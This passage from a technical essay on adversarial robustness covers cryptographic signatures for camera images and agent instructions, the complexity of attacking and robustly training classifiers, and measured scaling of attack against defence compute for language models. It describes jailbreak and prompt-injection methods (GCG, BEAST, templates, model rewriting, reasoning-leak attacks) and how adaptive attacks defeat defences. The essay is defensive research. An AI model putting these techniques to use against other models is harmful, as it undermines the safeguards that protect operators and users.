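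Suppose the attacker chooses the measure after training. The attacker alters one encryption at a time and finds out which key the model has stored by watching whether its accuracy changes. They then choose the measure that lets them change that encryption freely, and replace it with an encryption of the wrong label. A model with all three keys could take a majority vote and be safe, but it would have to be three times as large.

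The difference grows with more keys. In an example with 10,000 encryptions, a model of size $10^{10}$ is enough if the learner knows the measure. If the attacker chooses the measure later, a safe model must have size at least $2.5 \times 10^{12}$, which is 250 times as large. Döttling and colleagues conclude that for some tasks the only defence is to store essentially all the training data.

The signed task's security also depends on how changes are measured. Its proof counts altered bits, and replacing the encoded key alters a great many. But a person looking at the picture never sees the key. If the attacker only has to avoid changes that a viewer would notice, they can replace the key with their own and use it to sign whatever altered picture they like. The fresh-key construction fails completely under that measure, while the version with a published key remains secure.

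Harmless edits such as cropping or compressing a photograph break an ordinary signature, even though the picture looks the same. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) defines signatures that stay valid after small changes to a message, and uses them to mark text so that the mark survives light editing. Using them to protect a fragile classifier would be risky, because adversarial examples are also small changes, and a signature that stays valid after every small change stays valid after the harmful ones too.

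### Where inputs can carry signatures

Signed inputs are most practical when they come from a few known devices and the classifier receives exactly the file the device signed. A camera is a natural candidate, but the protection depends on where the signing happens. Under C2PA, an industry standard for recording where a file came from, an ordinary app can sign a picture. *Signing Right Away* (2025) points out that such an app cannot check that the pixels came from the camera's sensor. The app will therefore put a valid signature on a fake picture.

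In September 2026, Apple (2026) published the design of an optional iPhone camera mode that signs pictures at the sensor. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, welcomed it after more than a decade of campaigning for such cameras, which began when people dismissed real footage from places such as Syria as fake. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, describe how it works:

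1. The sensor signs the raw pixels with a private key that, according to Apple, never leaves it.
2. A secure processor in the phone signs the sensor's signature together with some of the camera's settings.
3. The phone sends the raw picture to Apple's servers, which check both signatures, turn the raw data into a viewable photograph and sign the result.

The last step is necessary because colour correction and compression change the pixels, so the sensor's signature no longer matches the photograph people see. Viewers therefore have to trust Apple's processing software as well as the sensor. Husain and Nguyen stress that the cryptographic checks on those servers identify which program is running but don't prove how it behaves. In a simulation of such a system, they ran two programs that passed the same checks and returned identical photographs, but one secretly kept enough data to reconstruct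 its input.

The sensor's keys also use elliptic-curve cryptography, and the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on December 5 may affect it. If so, one link in Apple's chain depends on a hardness assumption that may no longer hold. Apple's final signature includes a post-quantum scheme, but that wouldn't help if someone could forge the signatures the servers check first.

Even with perfect signatures, an attacker can alter the scene in front of the camera, for example by putting stickers on a road sign. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers immediately raised the possibility of photographing a screen, in which case the sensor would sign a genuine photo of a fake image. To fool a classifier this way, an attacker needs an alteration that still works after a camera captures it, which is harder than editing a file but doesn't require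 breaking any cryptography.

Signatures are also well suited to instructions from a known party. AI agents read web pages, documents and the output of other programs. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) describes how instructions hidden in that material can redirect an agent from its task. A user or employer could sign their instructions, and ordinary software could check the signatures before the agent takes any consequential action. The check has to happen outside the language model, because a model that reads signed and unsigned text together may still follow the unsigned part. Signing every document the agent reads isn't realistic, and a trusted colleague can sign a report without noticing that it quotes an attacker's text.

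Signatures offer no protection when the attacker is an authorised sender. Someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot writes the request themselves and can sign it with a valid key. Spam filters, malware scanners and services that accept public uploads have much the same problem, because they must judge material from unvetted senders. A signature can help trace or ban a sender, but these systems still need a classifier that can recognise harmful inputs.

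## When computational hardness works against the defender

Garg and colleagues' signature scheme gives the attacker a hard problem to solve. Defenders have a problem of their own, because somebody has to find a robust classifier before anyone can use it. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints*, suggested that this search may be what keeps known classifiers vulnerable. They set out four possible explanations:

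1. No robust classifier exists.
2. One exists, but finding it takes too many training examples.
3. A modest number of examples is enough, but finding it takes too much computation.
4. A fast method exists and nobody has discovered it yet.

People recognise photographs with few mistakes, which counts against the first explanation for natural images. Bubeck and colleagues proved a theorem that counts against the second and constructed tasks for which the third is true.

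### Few examples can be enough

Suppose a learner has unlimited time and a finite list of candidate classifiers, at least one of them robust. For each candidate, the learner counts the training examples on which some permitted change produces a wrong label, then keeps the candidate with the lowest count. A bad candidate may look good by luck, but the chance of that falls exponentially with the number of examples, so the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. If the list has $2^{1000}$ candidates and the best fails on 1% of inputs, the learner needs around 140,000 examples, ignoring a constant factor, to find one that fails on at most 2%.

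The theorem also covers infinite families of tasks whose data resemble the output of a neural network. The number of examples needed for these tasks grows roughly with the network's number of weights times its number of layers. Robust learning can still need more data than ordinary learning. In one task with two Gaussian clusters in $d$ dimensions, a single example is enough for ordinary accuracy, but robustness takes at least about $\sqrt{d}$ examples. The theorem shows that about $d$ examples are enough for robustness in that task.

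But going through $2^{1000}$ candidates is as hopeless as key search, so the theorem gives no practical way to train anything.

### Tasks that defeat efficient learners

Bubeck and colleagues' first task is hard for *statistical query* learners. Such a learner can choose a quantity and receive its average over all the data, with a small error, but has no access to individual examples. Many standard methods fit this description, including stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks.

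The task's two classes have the same bell-shaped distribution in most directions. They can be told apart only within a hidden set of directions, and even there their averages match a bell curve's so closely that queries reveal almost nothing. One extra coordinate is 0 for one class and a small number $\rho$ for the other. A simple linear classifier that uses this coordinate gets every natural input right, but an attacker who can change the input by $\rho$ can erase the difference. A robust classifier has to use the hidden directions, and finding them takes exponentially many queries, even if the error in each answer is exponentially small.

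The restriction to statistical queries is a weakness. Bubeck and colleagues thought it unlikely that a fast method existed outside the model, because the only known exceptions involved linear equations over finite number systems. Two years later, Song and colleagues showed a different kind of exception, a noiseless cosine that a lattice algorithm can learn quickly but statistical-query methods cannot.

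*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) presents a second construction, which rules out every efficient learner under a cryptographic assumption. A *pseudorandom generator* stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can tell from a truly random one. The learner's task is to classify an input string as pseudorandom or truly random.

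If seeds are 500 bits long and strings are 1,000 bits long, the generator can produce at most $2^{500}$ of the $2^{1000}$ possible strings, and fewer than one random string in two billion lies within 100 bits of any string it can produce. A classifier with unlimited time could compare an input with every possible output and would almost always be right, even after an attacker had changed 50 bits, but an efficient classifier can do no better than guess.

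They wanted a task with a robust classifier that runs fast but is infeasible to learn, so they used a generator with a *trapdoor*, a secret that lets its holder recognise the generator's outputs. This generator repeatedly takes square roots modulo a product of two secret primes, as in Rabin's cipher, and outputs whether each root is odd or even. The primes are the trapdoor, and training examples don't reveal them. Adding a coordinate that repeats the label makes ordinary, non-robust learning trivial.

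Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, pointed out that someone who knows the primes can identify an intact string, but nobody knows how to use the primes efficiently on a damaged one. That person could try undoing every possible change, but the number of combinations rises from about 167 million for up to three flipped bits in 1,000 to around $10^{85}$ for up to 50. Encoding the string with an error-correcting code solves this problem.

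### Separations from weaker assumptions

Degwekar and colleagues also built a simpler task from a pseudorandom function $F_k$ with a secret key $k$. Each input starts with its label, written as one bit. The rest encodes a random string $x$ and one more bit with an error-correcting code. That last bit is $F_k(x)$ for the first class and the opposite for the second.

An ordinary learner relies on the first bit, which an attacker can overwrite. A classifier that holds $k$ can decode the message, recompute $F_k(x)$ and give the right label even after an attacker changes an eighth of the encoded bits. A learner without $k$ would have to predict $F_k$ on strings it has never seen, so it can only guess. This result assumes only that one-way functions exist, not that factoring is hard. If the designer replaces $F_k$ with a function that no efficient algorithm can compute on average, then no efficient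 robust classifier exists, though a slow one does.

These tasks hide a key in the data and are as contrived as Garg and colleagues' signed pictures. Another of Degwekar and colleagues' tasks is somewhat more natural. One class consists of the valid words of a random error-correcting code, and the other of the same words with every bit flipped. A learner can easily tell the classes apart and even produce new examples of each. But once an attacker flips a small share of the bits, even at random, telling the classes apart is as hard as *learning parity with noise*, a long-studied problem of finding a pattern in equations when some of them are wrong.

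### The win-win argument

Degwekar and colleagues then asked whether such tasks are likely to arise outside a proof. They considered a task for which a robust classifier exists, but one efficient attack defeats every classifier an efficient learner can find. When this attack is applied to examples of both classes, the robust classifier can still separate the two attacked collections, but no efficient learner can tell them apart. By a standard theorem, any such pair of collections can be used to build a one-way function, which is enough for secret-key encryption.

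If a learner can also generate fresh examples, the result resembles public-key encryption. The sender encrypts a bit by drawing an example of the corresponding class and attacking it, and the receiver decrypts with the robust classifier. This falls short of a full scheme because the sender can't draw fresh examples for every task, and natural tasks don't come with a robust classifier.

So either efficient robust learning is possible or cryptographers gain a new tool. Degwekar and colleagues would find it very surprising if public-key cryptography could be built from image classification tasks. They therefore tentatively suggest that when a robust classifier exists for a natural task, there is also an efficient way to find one.

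That suggestion has a large gap, which they acknowledge. The theorem assumes a single attack that works on every learned classifier without examining it, whereas real attackers fit their attacks to the model. Nobody has shown that hardness against attacks that query the classifier yields a one-way function. Robust image classification could therefore be intractable against attacks fitted to the model without producing any cryptography.

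*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) gives better support for optimism. It proves that when data follow independent bell curves and the permitted changes are small, robust learning takes about as long as ordinary learning. The usual method fits a polynomial to the labels, but an accurate polynomial can still put a boundary close to many inputs. Measuring exactly how much a polynomial varies around an input is NP-hard. Lange and colleagues avoid this measurement by adding one variable and restricting the polynomial's slopes, so that the polynomial itself provides approximate limits on how much it varies.

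The algorithms' running time is about $d^{K^2/\varepsilon^2}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, $K$ measures how much of the data lies near the best classifier's boundary, and $\varepsilon$ is the extra error allowed. With $K = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 1,000 dimensions, that is about $10^{300}$ steps. Robustness adds little to the running time in this setting, but ordinary learning with a guarantee was already impractical.

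### Attacking and training at different levels

Marro and Lombardi compared the attacker's and defender's problems directly, without assuming anything about the data. They studied ReLU networks, which use only addition, multiplication by constants, and an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero.

Finding an adversarial example is a problem in NP, because anyone can check a proposed solution by running the network once. It is also NP-complete, which means it is at least as hard as every other problem in NP.

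Training for robustness means finding weights for which no permitted change to an input alters its label. Proposed weights are not quick to check, because checking them means ruling out every adversarial example. The problem belongs to $\Sigma_2^P$, the class of problems whose solutions could be checked quickly given instant answers to problems in NP. Marro and Lombardi proved that robust training is among the hardest problems in this class, even for a single input. NP and $\Sigma_2^P$ are the first two levels of the *polynomial hierarchy*, and most computer scientists believe that each level is strictly harder than the one below.

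*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows that the wording of a question about a network's inputs determines its level of computational hardness. Asking whether some input has a given effect is a first-level question. Asking whether there is a pattern that has that effect on every input is a second-level question, and a buyer faces it when checking whether a supplier has planted a *backdoor*, a trigger pattern that makes the network misbehave.

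Marro and Lombardi offer the difference in levels as a reason attackers keep breaking defences. However, their theorem depends on a rule about which weights are allowed. Without one, a designer could make the network perfectly robust by setting every weight to zero, because it would then give every input the same label. Their proof uses networks whose weights and inputs stand for the true-or-false choices in a logical formula, and they make no claim about how likely training is to produce such a network.

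### Counter-Attack

The theorem is about training, so a defender might do better to check each input on arrival. Marro and Lombardi describe a defence of this kind, called *Counter-Attack*:

1. The classifier receives an input and computes its label.
2. The defender attacks that input, looking for a change of size at most $\varepsilon$ that alters the label.
3. If there is one, the system flags the input and rejects it or passes it to a person. Otherwise it returns the label.

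Suppose an attacker changes a picture of a dog by less than $\varepsilon$ and gets the label "cat". The original picture is then within $\varepsilon$ of the altered one, so an exact search finds a change that alters the label, and the system flags the picture. To get past the check, the attacker has to change the picture more, until every input within $\varepsilon$ of it has the same wrong label.

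| Task | Question | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Attack an ordinary network | Is there a permitted change that alters the label? | NP |
| Train a robust network | Are there weights for which no permitted change alters the label? | $\Sigma_2^P$ |
| Run Counter-Attack | Is there a change of at most $\varepsilon$ that alters this input's label? | NP |
| Fool Counter-Attack | Is there a wrongly labelled input whose neighbours all have the same label? | $\Sigma_2^P$ |

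Counter-Attack gives the attacker a harder problem than the defender. But the defender now has to solve an NP-hard problem for every honest user, and the complexity levels describe only the hardest cases. Marro and Lombardi expect the check to be easy to fool in practice if the attacker may make changes much larger than $\varepsilon$. The check also flags every honest input within $\varepsilon$ of a decision boundary, which could be nearly all honest inputs if the classifier is fragile.

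The levels also don't explain why ciphers are safe. Finding a cipher's key is in NP, because anyone can test a guess quickly. Encrypting a message takes polynomial time, so the attacker's problem is one level above the user's, as it is for an undefended ReLU network. A cipher's safety relies on average-case hardness, and Marro and Lombardi don't prove anything comparable about typical inputs to Counter-Attack.

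Counter-Attack uses much more computation per input than the classifier it protects. For language models, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient filter weaker than the model it guards can reliably screen out every harmful input.

### Fast attacks against exact ones

An exact search guarantees an answer but can take exponential time. Faster checks leave some cases undecided, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains. Marro and Lombardi's comparison of seven fast attacks with an exact solver, mentioned earlier, therefore tested whether ordinary attacks, which guarantee nothing, could replace the exact search.

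They took about 2,300 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and for each dataset they trained nine small networks with roughly 2,000 to 80,000 weights.

The fast methods overestimated the distance to the nearest adversarial example only slightly, and very consistently. A linear formula based on the fast result accounted for over 99% of the variation in the exact distance. The two distances differed by less than one brightness level for more than 98% of CIFAR-10 pictures and nearly 80% of MNIST pictures.

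The difference in computation was much larger. The exact searches, a thorough version of the fast attacks and some test runs together took about 45,000 processor-core hours, or roughly one hour for each pairing of picture and network. A quicker version of the fast attacks was about as accurate and covered every pairing in about eight hours on one desktop computer with a graphics card.

These figures leave out the 12% of MNIST cases and 16% of CIFAR-10 cases in which the solver couldn't confirm that it had found the nearest example, and those may well include the hardest cases. The figures are also averages over ordinary test pictures, whereas someone trying to fool a fast version of Counter-Attack would look for inputs on which the fast methods fail. The averages can't show how hard those inputs are to find.

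### Hard problems with easy instances

The experiment shows how little protection NP-completeness gives against an attacker, who needs only a change within the limit, not the smallest possible one. If the limit is 8 brightness levels and a fast method always finds a change 5% larger than the smallest, it fails only on vulnerable pictures whose nearest adversarial example is between 7.6 and 8 levels away.

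An attacker can also skip the hard pictures, since NP-completeness concerns only the worst cases. Wurm notes that even a problem at the second level can have easy instances. In the random two-layer networks described earlier, nearly all instances are easy.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that at least some of the hard networks stay hard to verify when their weights change slightly. Soltanalian encoded logical formulas in small networks and added random noise to every weight, with a standard deviation of about 0.0005. The noise left the correct answer unchanged with probability above 99.96%, so a method that could quickly verify all such noisy networks would also solve problems that computer scientists believe are intractable. But he chose the networks before adding the noise, and doesn't claim that typical trained networks are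 hard to verify.

The same limits give defenders some reason for hope. A training method only has to find robust weights for the network its designer wants to use, not for every possible network, and it can tolerate some failures. The record of broken defences also doesn't show that training is intractable, because those defences would have failed whether robust weights were infeasible to find or their designers had used the wrong method.

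## Measurements of attack compute against defence compute

Researchers can learn little from complexity theory about how hard it is to fool a typical trained network, so they have to measure the exponent relating attack compute to defence compute. They can train versions of a model with different amounts of defence compute, find how much compute an attacker needs to reach the same success rate against each, and plot attack compute against defence compute on logarithmic scales. The slope of the line is the exponent. The experiment is simple in principle, but each point on the graph requires a training run and a long series of attacks.

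The first scaling studies dealt with image classifiers. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues in 2023, and Brian Bartoldson and colleagues in 2024, fitted formulas for how robustness improves as developers use more compute for adversarial training. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* reports that both groups concluded scale alone would not solve the robustness problem, and that little earlier work on images or language had explicitly compared attack compute with defence compute.

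### More adversarial training on the same model

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, by Nikolaus Howe and colleagues, came close to the full experiment. The researchers attacked language models from two openly available families, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The Pythia models had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters (weights), and the Qwen2.5 models had between 0.5 and 14 billion. The researchers turned most of the models into classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam, telling positive film reviews from negative ones, and checking whether two passwords match. A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, so nobody has to judge whether an attack worked.

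All three attacks add a short string to the end of a text. The simplest tries ten random tokens (words or fragments of words) at a time until the attack succeeds. The strongest, GCG, uses the model's gradients to decide which of the ten tokens to replace and with what. The third, BEAST, needs no gradients and builds a string of 25 tokens one at a time, keeping the seven most promising candidates at each step.

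Without any defence, larger models were not consistently harder to fool. GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model on film reviews and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, one model was easier to fool than another that was over 50 times smaller, and on a task that compares the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers adversarially, in rounds:

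1. They attacked 200 training examples with GCG and added the results to a pool.
2. They trained the model on 1,000 examples, some from the pool and some unaltered.
3. They saved a copy of the model and began the next round with a slightly stronger attack.

On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and more rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved. Howe and colleagues calculated how much compute GCG needed to succeed 2% of the time on the saved copies, and plotted it against the compute spent on adversarial training.

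The slope was below 1 at every model size, so attack compute grew more slowly than defence compute. Howe and colleagues present the slopes as lines on a graph, but the exact values matter. If the defender uses a hundred times as much compute, attack compute rises 63-fold at a slope of 0.9 but only fourfold at 0.3.

The defence axis counts the compute for a whole training run, which protects the model on every input, while the attack axis counts the compute for attacking a single input. In one Pythia example, GCG fooled the undefended spam classifier half the time using a millionth of the compute that went into *pretraining*, the model's initial training on general text. Adversarial training cut that success rate to under 10% using ten millionths of the pretraining compute, about as much as ten attacks. A spammer who had to alter a thousand emails separately would use far more compute than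 the defender, but someone who needed to get only one email through might use less.

### The same attack on larger models

Howe and colleagues argue that defenders may still win in the long run, even though a slope below 1 seems to favour the attacker. On their graph, the lines for larger models lie further up and to the left, so the same defence compute gives larger models more protection. If this trend continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more compute than training it to resist.

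*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (October 2026), Jeremy Canale's reanalysis of their data, gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. It covers Pythia spam classifiers of eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, and Canale registered the method before examining the results. The defence compute needed to reduce the success rate of a 128-step GCG attack to 10% grew as model size to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). The largest model has about 340 times as many parameters as the smallest and needed about 33 times as much defence compute. As a share of pretraining compute, defence compute fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to about 0.03% for the largest.

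The figure of 0.60, for which lower is better for the defender, can be converted to a cost exponent by including the attacker's compute. The attack always takes 128 steps, and each step involves running the model, so the attacker's FLOPs grow in proportion to model size. For a model ten times larger, the attacker needs ten times as much compute and the defender about four times as much. The cost exponent is therefore 1/0.60, or about 1.7, and Canale's interval converts to a range of 1.3 to 2.4.

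However, this counts only adversarial training. Somebody also has to pretrain the larger model, and for Pythia that takes compute in proportion to its size. Since pretraining accounts for over 99% of the total, including it brings the exponent down to about 1:

| How the defender spends more | What counts as defence cost | Cost exponent |
|---|---|---|
| More adversarial training on the same model | Adversarial training | Below 1 |
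| A larger model, trained to the same resistance | Adversarial training | About 1.7 |
| A larger model, trained to the same resistance | Adversarial training and pretraining | About 1 |

A developer who was going to build the larger model anyway can reasonably ignore the compute used for pretraining. But the attacker needs more compute here only because the larger model takes more compute to run, and that increase also applies to honest users' queries.

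The estimate of 0.60 may also be too low. To save compute, Howe and colleagues trained their smallest models for 60 rounds and their largest for only five, strengthening the training attack much faster over those five rounds. Canale thinks this probably inflated the compute figures for the small models. If so, the true value is higher and the defender's advantage from size is smaller. The four smallest models shared the same recipe, but the estimate from them, 0.25, has an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to settle the question.

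A more serious problem with extrapolating to larger models arises when the attacker puts the string somewhere else. Howe and colleagues trained their models on strings at the end of a text, then tested strings inserted nine-tenths of the way through. Large models kept most of their resistance and small ones kept less. No model of any size reliably resisted a string at the very beginning. They ran that test only once for each model because it took a lot of compute, but the results show no sign that greater size would solve the problem.

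A defender can train on examples with strings added at the beginning, but an attacker can then look for another variation. Training on a weak attack may also not help much against a strong one. Canale found that when Pythia models were trained on random strings, GCG's lowest success rates on the four tasks were between 15% and 35%. If extra training has no effect on some attack, the cost exponent for that attack is zero, however good it is for the attacks in the training data.

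### The cheapest attack sets the price

An attacker can also switch to a different method. *Risk Under Pressure* (June 2026), by Malikeh Ehghaghi, Boglárka Ecsedi and colleagues, compares three ways of jailbreaking chat models: GCG, using a second language model to rewrite the request after each refusal, and putting the request into ready-made templates. Each attack had up to ten steps for each of 200 harmful requests, and another language model judged whether each reply was harmful.

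The table gives the average compute used by the point at which half the requests had succeeded, in TFLOPs (trillions of FLOPs), for three sizes of Qwen2.5. The exponents follow from the first and last sizes:

| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion | Exponent in model size | Success in ten steps at 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients (GCG) | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 | 1.1 | 73% |
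| Rewriting by a second model | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 | 0.35 | 97% |
| Templates | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 0.4 | 94% |

The exponents of 1.1 for gradient attacks and 0.4 for templates fit the conclusion of Ehghaghi and colleagues that model size deters gradient attacks far more than templates, but 0.4 is suspiciously low. A model with 14 times as many parameters needs about 14 times the compute to write a reply of the same length, so an attacker who needs at least as many replies should use at least 14 times as much compute, which is an exponent of at least 1. Templates succeeded less often on the larger model (94% after ten steps, compared with 99% on the smaller one), yet the compute they used rose only 2.8-fold.

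The judge probably explains the difference. The formula for attack compute includes the compute the judge uses to read each reply, which doesn't depend on the size of the model under attack. When an attack on a small model takes little compute, the judge accounts for most of it, which hides much of the growth in attack compute.

It is hard to tell how much compute was counted for the judge. The judge has eight billion parameters, and reading the stated 1,800 to 2,200 tokens would take it about 29 to 35 TFLOPs a step, far more than the 8.2 TFLOPs in the table. Without any judge, even ten steps against the smallest model would use only 2 or 3 TFLOPs, so the table probably includes a few TFLOPs a step for the judge. An attacker who reads the replies personally wouldn't need that compute, and without it the exponent for templates would probably be at least 1 too.

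So these results are weak evidence that template attacks scale differently from gradient attacks, but much better evidence about which kind needs less compute. Against the largest model, templates succeeded more often than GCG with about an eighteenth of the compute. Leaving out the judge's compute would widen that gap.

An attacker with several methods pays for the cheapest one that works:

$$A = \min(A_{\text{gradient}}, A_{\text{rewriting}}, A_{\text{template}}, \dots)$$

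Extra safety training only slightly raised the minimum compute an attacker needed against a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that Ehghaghi and colleagues tested. It increased the compute needed for the rewriting attack by 43%, but for templates, the attack that needed the least compute, the increase was only 16%. The training also made GCG more effective: GCG did not reach a 50% success rate within ten steps on the original model, but reached it with 189 TFLOPs on the safety-trained one.

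Further training can even reduce the compute needed for the least demanding attack. Tulu 3, an openly documented model with eight billion parameters, went through three stages of training after pretraining. Template attacks needed 52.4 TFLOPs after the first stage, 40.9 after the second and 25.7 after the third. The later stages had other goals besides safety, but a developer who tested the model only after the first stage would have overestimated its final resistance by a factor of about two.

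All these amounts of compute are tiny. A modern data-centre chip can do hundreds of trillions of operations a second, so even the 400 TFLOPs for GCG would take only seconds at full speed. An exponent that favours the defender would have to hold over an enormous range before compute alone deterred attackers.

### More reasoning for each query

Adversarial training works best when developers know what attackers will do. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can list every attack in advance. Even very large training runs have left many mistakes. The paper cites a 2024 image classifier with about a billion parameters that still misclassified 29% of attacked ImageNet pictures after adversarial training on about five billion examples.

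They tried increasing *inference-time compute* instead, the computation a model uses to process an input. They mainly tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI models that reason in writing before they answer. They varied how much the models reasoned and did not train them against the attacks in the tests.

In a typical test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker wrote to get a particular wrong answer, such as 42. Zaremba and colleagues varied both the model's reasoning time and the attacker's resources, including the length of the passage and the number of attempts. For any fixed amount of these resources, the attack success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The results were much the same for attacks that hid instructions in web pages.

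Unlike most defences, longer reasoning also improves answers to honest questions. But an operator who can't tell which queries are attacks has to spend the extra compute on all of them. If one query in a thousand is an attack, making the model reason twice as long means using extra compute on the 999 honest queries too.

A success rate that falls towards zero when the attacker's compute is fixed also doesn't determine the cost exponent, since attackers can use more compute too. An experiment with human attackers gives more direct evidence. Forty testers tried to get forbidden content from o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three levels in between. If the highest level used twice as much compute as the lowest, the exponent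 would be about 1. If it used ten times as much, the exponent would be about 0.3.

More reasoning did little to stop attacks when the rules were unclear. An automated attacker could often remove the stated bad intention from a harmful request and ask for general information that was still useful. It was then debatable whether answering broke any rule, and such attacks worked within a few attempts at every level of reasoning.

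Attackers can also influence how much a model reasons, whereas they can't shorten a cipher's key. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less and so made it easier to fool, though it worked less well on o1-preview. At all but the lowest level of reasoning, attacks also succeeded more often when the model reasoned for unusually long, apparently because it had got stuck in an unproductive loop.

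Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the experiment on 12 open models. They controlled the length of the reasoning by cutting it off after a set number of tokens or adding the word "Wait" to make the model continue. One model, QwQ-32B, ignored about 35% of injected instructions when allowed 100 tokens of reasoning, and about 75% when allowed 16,000. Longer reasoning also helped models protect secrets in their instructions, but made little difference to how often they refused harmful requests.

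When QwQ-32B used up to 160 times as much reasoning, an attacker trying one injected instruction after another would need about four attempts for each success instead of 1.5. That is about 2.6 times as many attempts, so the number of attempts grew only as roughly the 0.2 power of the amount of reasoning.

The results reversed when Wu and colleagues assumed that the attacker could read the reasoning, as users of many open models can. They now counted a failure if forbidden material appeared anywhere in the reasoning, even if the final answer was fine. With the same increase in tokens, the model R1-Qwen-14B went from resisting about 90% of injected instructions to resisting below 20%.

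They explain this with a simple calculation. If every token has at least a small chance $p$ of revealing something forbidden, the chance that it happens somewhere in $L$ tokens is at least

$$1 - (1-p)^L$$

When $p$ is one in 10,000, this is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000 tokens. How much it matters depends on what the attacker wants. A secret password is exposed as soon as it appears in the reasoning. But someone who hides instructions in a document usually wants to change what the model finally does, so Wu and colleagues consider the drop for R1-Qwen-14B less worrying in practice.

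Hiding the reasoning doesn't remove the problem entirely. Some models can call other software while they reason, and a harmful call takes effect whether or not anyone sees it. In a simulation of this, one model's resistance fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning allowance rose from 100 tokens to 8,000. In a public contest, participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their hidden reasoning at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

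Extra reasoning was less effective against altered images. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, note that in the OpenAI experiments it reduced the success rate of one set of image attacks only from 46% to 39%. They suggest that reasoning can't stop an attack if the model can't make sense of the attacked input. If so, extra computation should help most when training has already made the model fairly robust.

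To test this, they attacked three related models that answer questions about images. Each attack used gradients to alter a picture until the model gave a chosen wrong answer about an object's shape, colour or texture. The defender added an instruction that contradicted the wrong answer and repeated it up to five times, a crude way of spending more compute on each query. The table shows the average number of steps the attack needed when it could make large changes to the picture:

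| Adversarial training | No instruction | Once | Three times | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Light | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| Heavy | 25.4 | 50.8 | 57.5 | 63.2 |

For the most heavily trained model, a single instruction doubled the number of steps. Repeating it four more times added only another quarter, and that increase is uncertain because the standard errors are 8 to 10 steps. The other two models gained very little, except that the lightly trained model went from 18.8 steps to 27.2 when the attack could make only small changes.

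Ordinary step-by-step reasoning showed a similar pattern on the attacked images used in the OpenAI experiments. It raised the accuracy of the model with heavy adversarial training from 62% to 73%, but a far larger model without this training, Llama-3.2-Vision-90B, improved only from 27% to 27.5%. The benefit of inference-time compute therefore depends on how much adversarial training the model has already had, and a fair estimate of defence compute should include both training and inference.

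### Attacks nobody has tried yet

The attack compute reported in these experiments is for the best attack that somebody ran. A better attack can only lower that figure, so each figure is an upper limit on the compute a skilled attacker would need. A cipher's work factor is also an upper limit, but people have spent decades trying to lower it, which nobody has done for these figures.

The exponents are less predictable, because a new attack could move them in either direction over the limited range that an experiment covers. Suppose the best known attack needs 100 units of compute against a weak defence and 1,000 against one that uses a hundred times more compute, which is an exponent of 0.5. Someone then finds an attack that needs 1 unit against the first defence and 100 against the second. Attacks now need less compute in both cases, but the exponent has risen to 1. Against a large enough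 defence, the new attack would need more compute than the old one, and attackers would switch back.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues designed attacks specifically to counter 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and hidden instructions. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Ehghaghi and colleagues explain that designers of such defences often report attack success rates near zero because they test on fixed collections of prompts, or with weak searches that aren't adapted to the defence.

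Some of the measurements above have the same weakness. Wu and colleagues used existing collections of prompts and describe their attacks as straightforward. Ehghaghi and colleagues say one limitation of their study is that it lacks attacks designed around a particular defence. Howe and colleagues ran GCG afresh against each trained model, but in most tests they left the attack string in the position used during training. Zaremba and colleagues included an attacker that learned from its failures and another that fed numbers directly into the model instead of text. When those numbers were unrestricted, the second attacker's success rate quickly approached 100%.

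The resulting errors in estimates of attack compute can be large. A designer who measures a success rate of 1% will estimate that an attacker needs about 100 attempts for each success. If a better attack works 90% of the time, the attacker needs about 1.1 attempts, so the estimate is about 90 times too high. That error is larger than the twentyfold increase in the compute GCG needs between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models.

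## How attack success grows with repeated attempts

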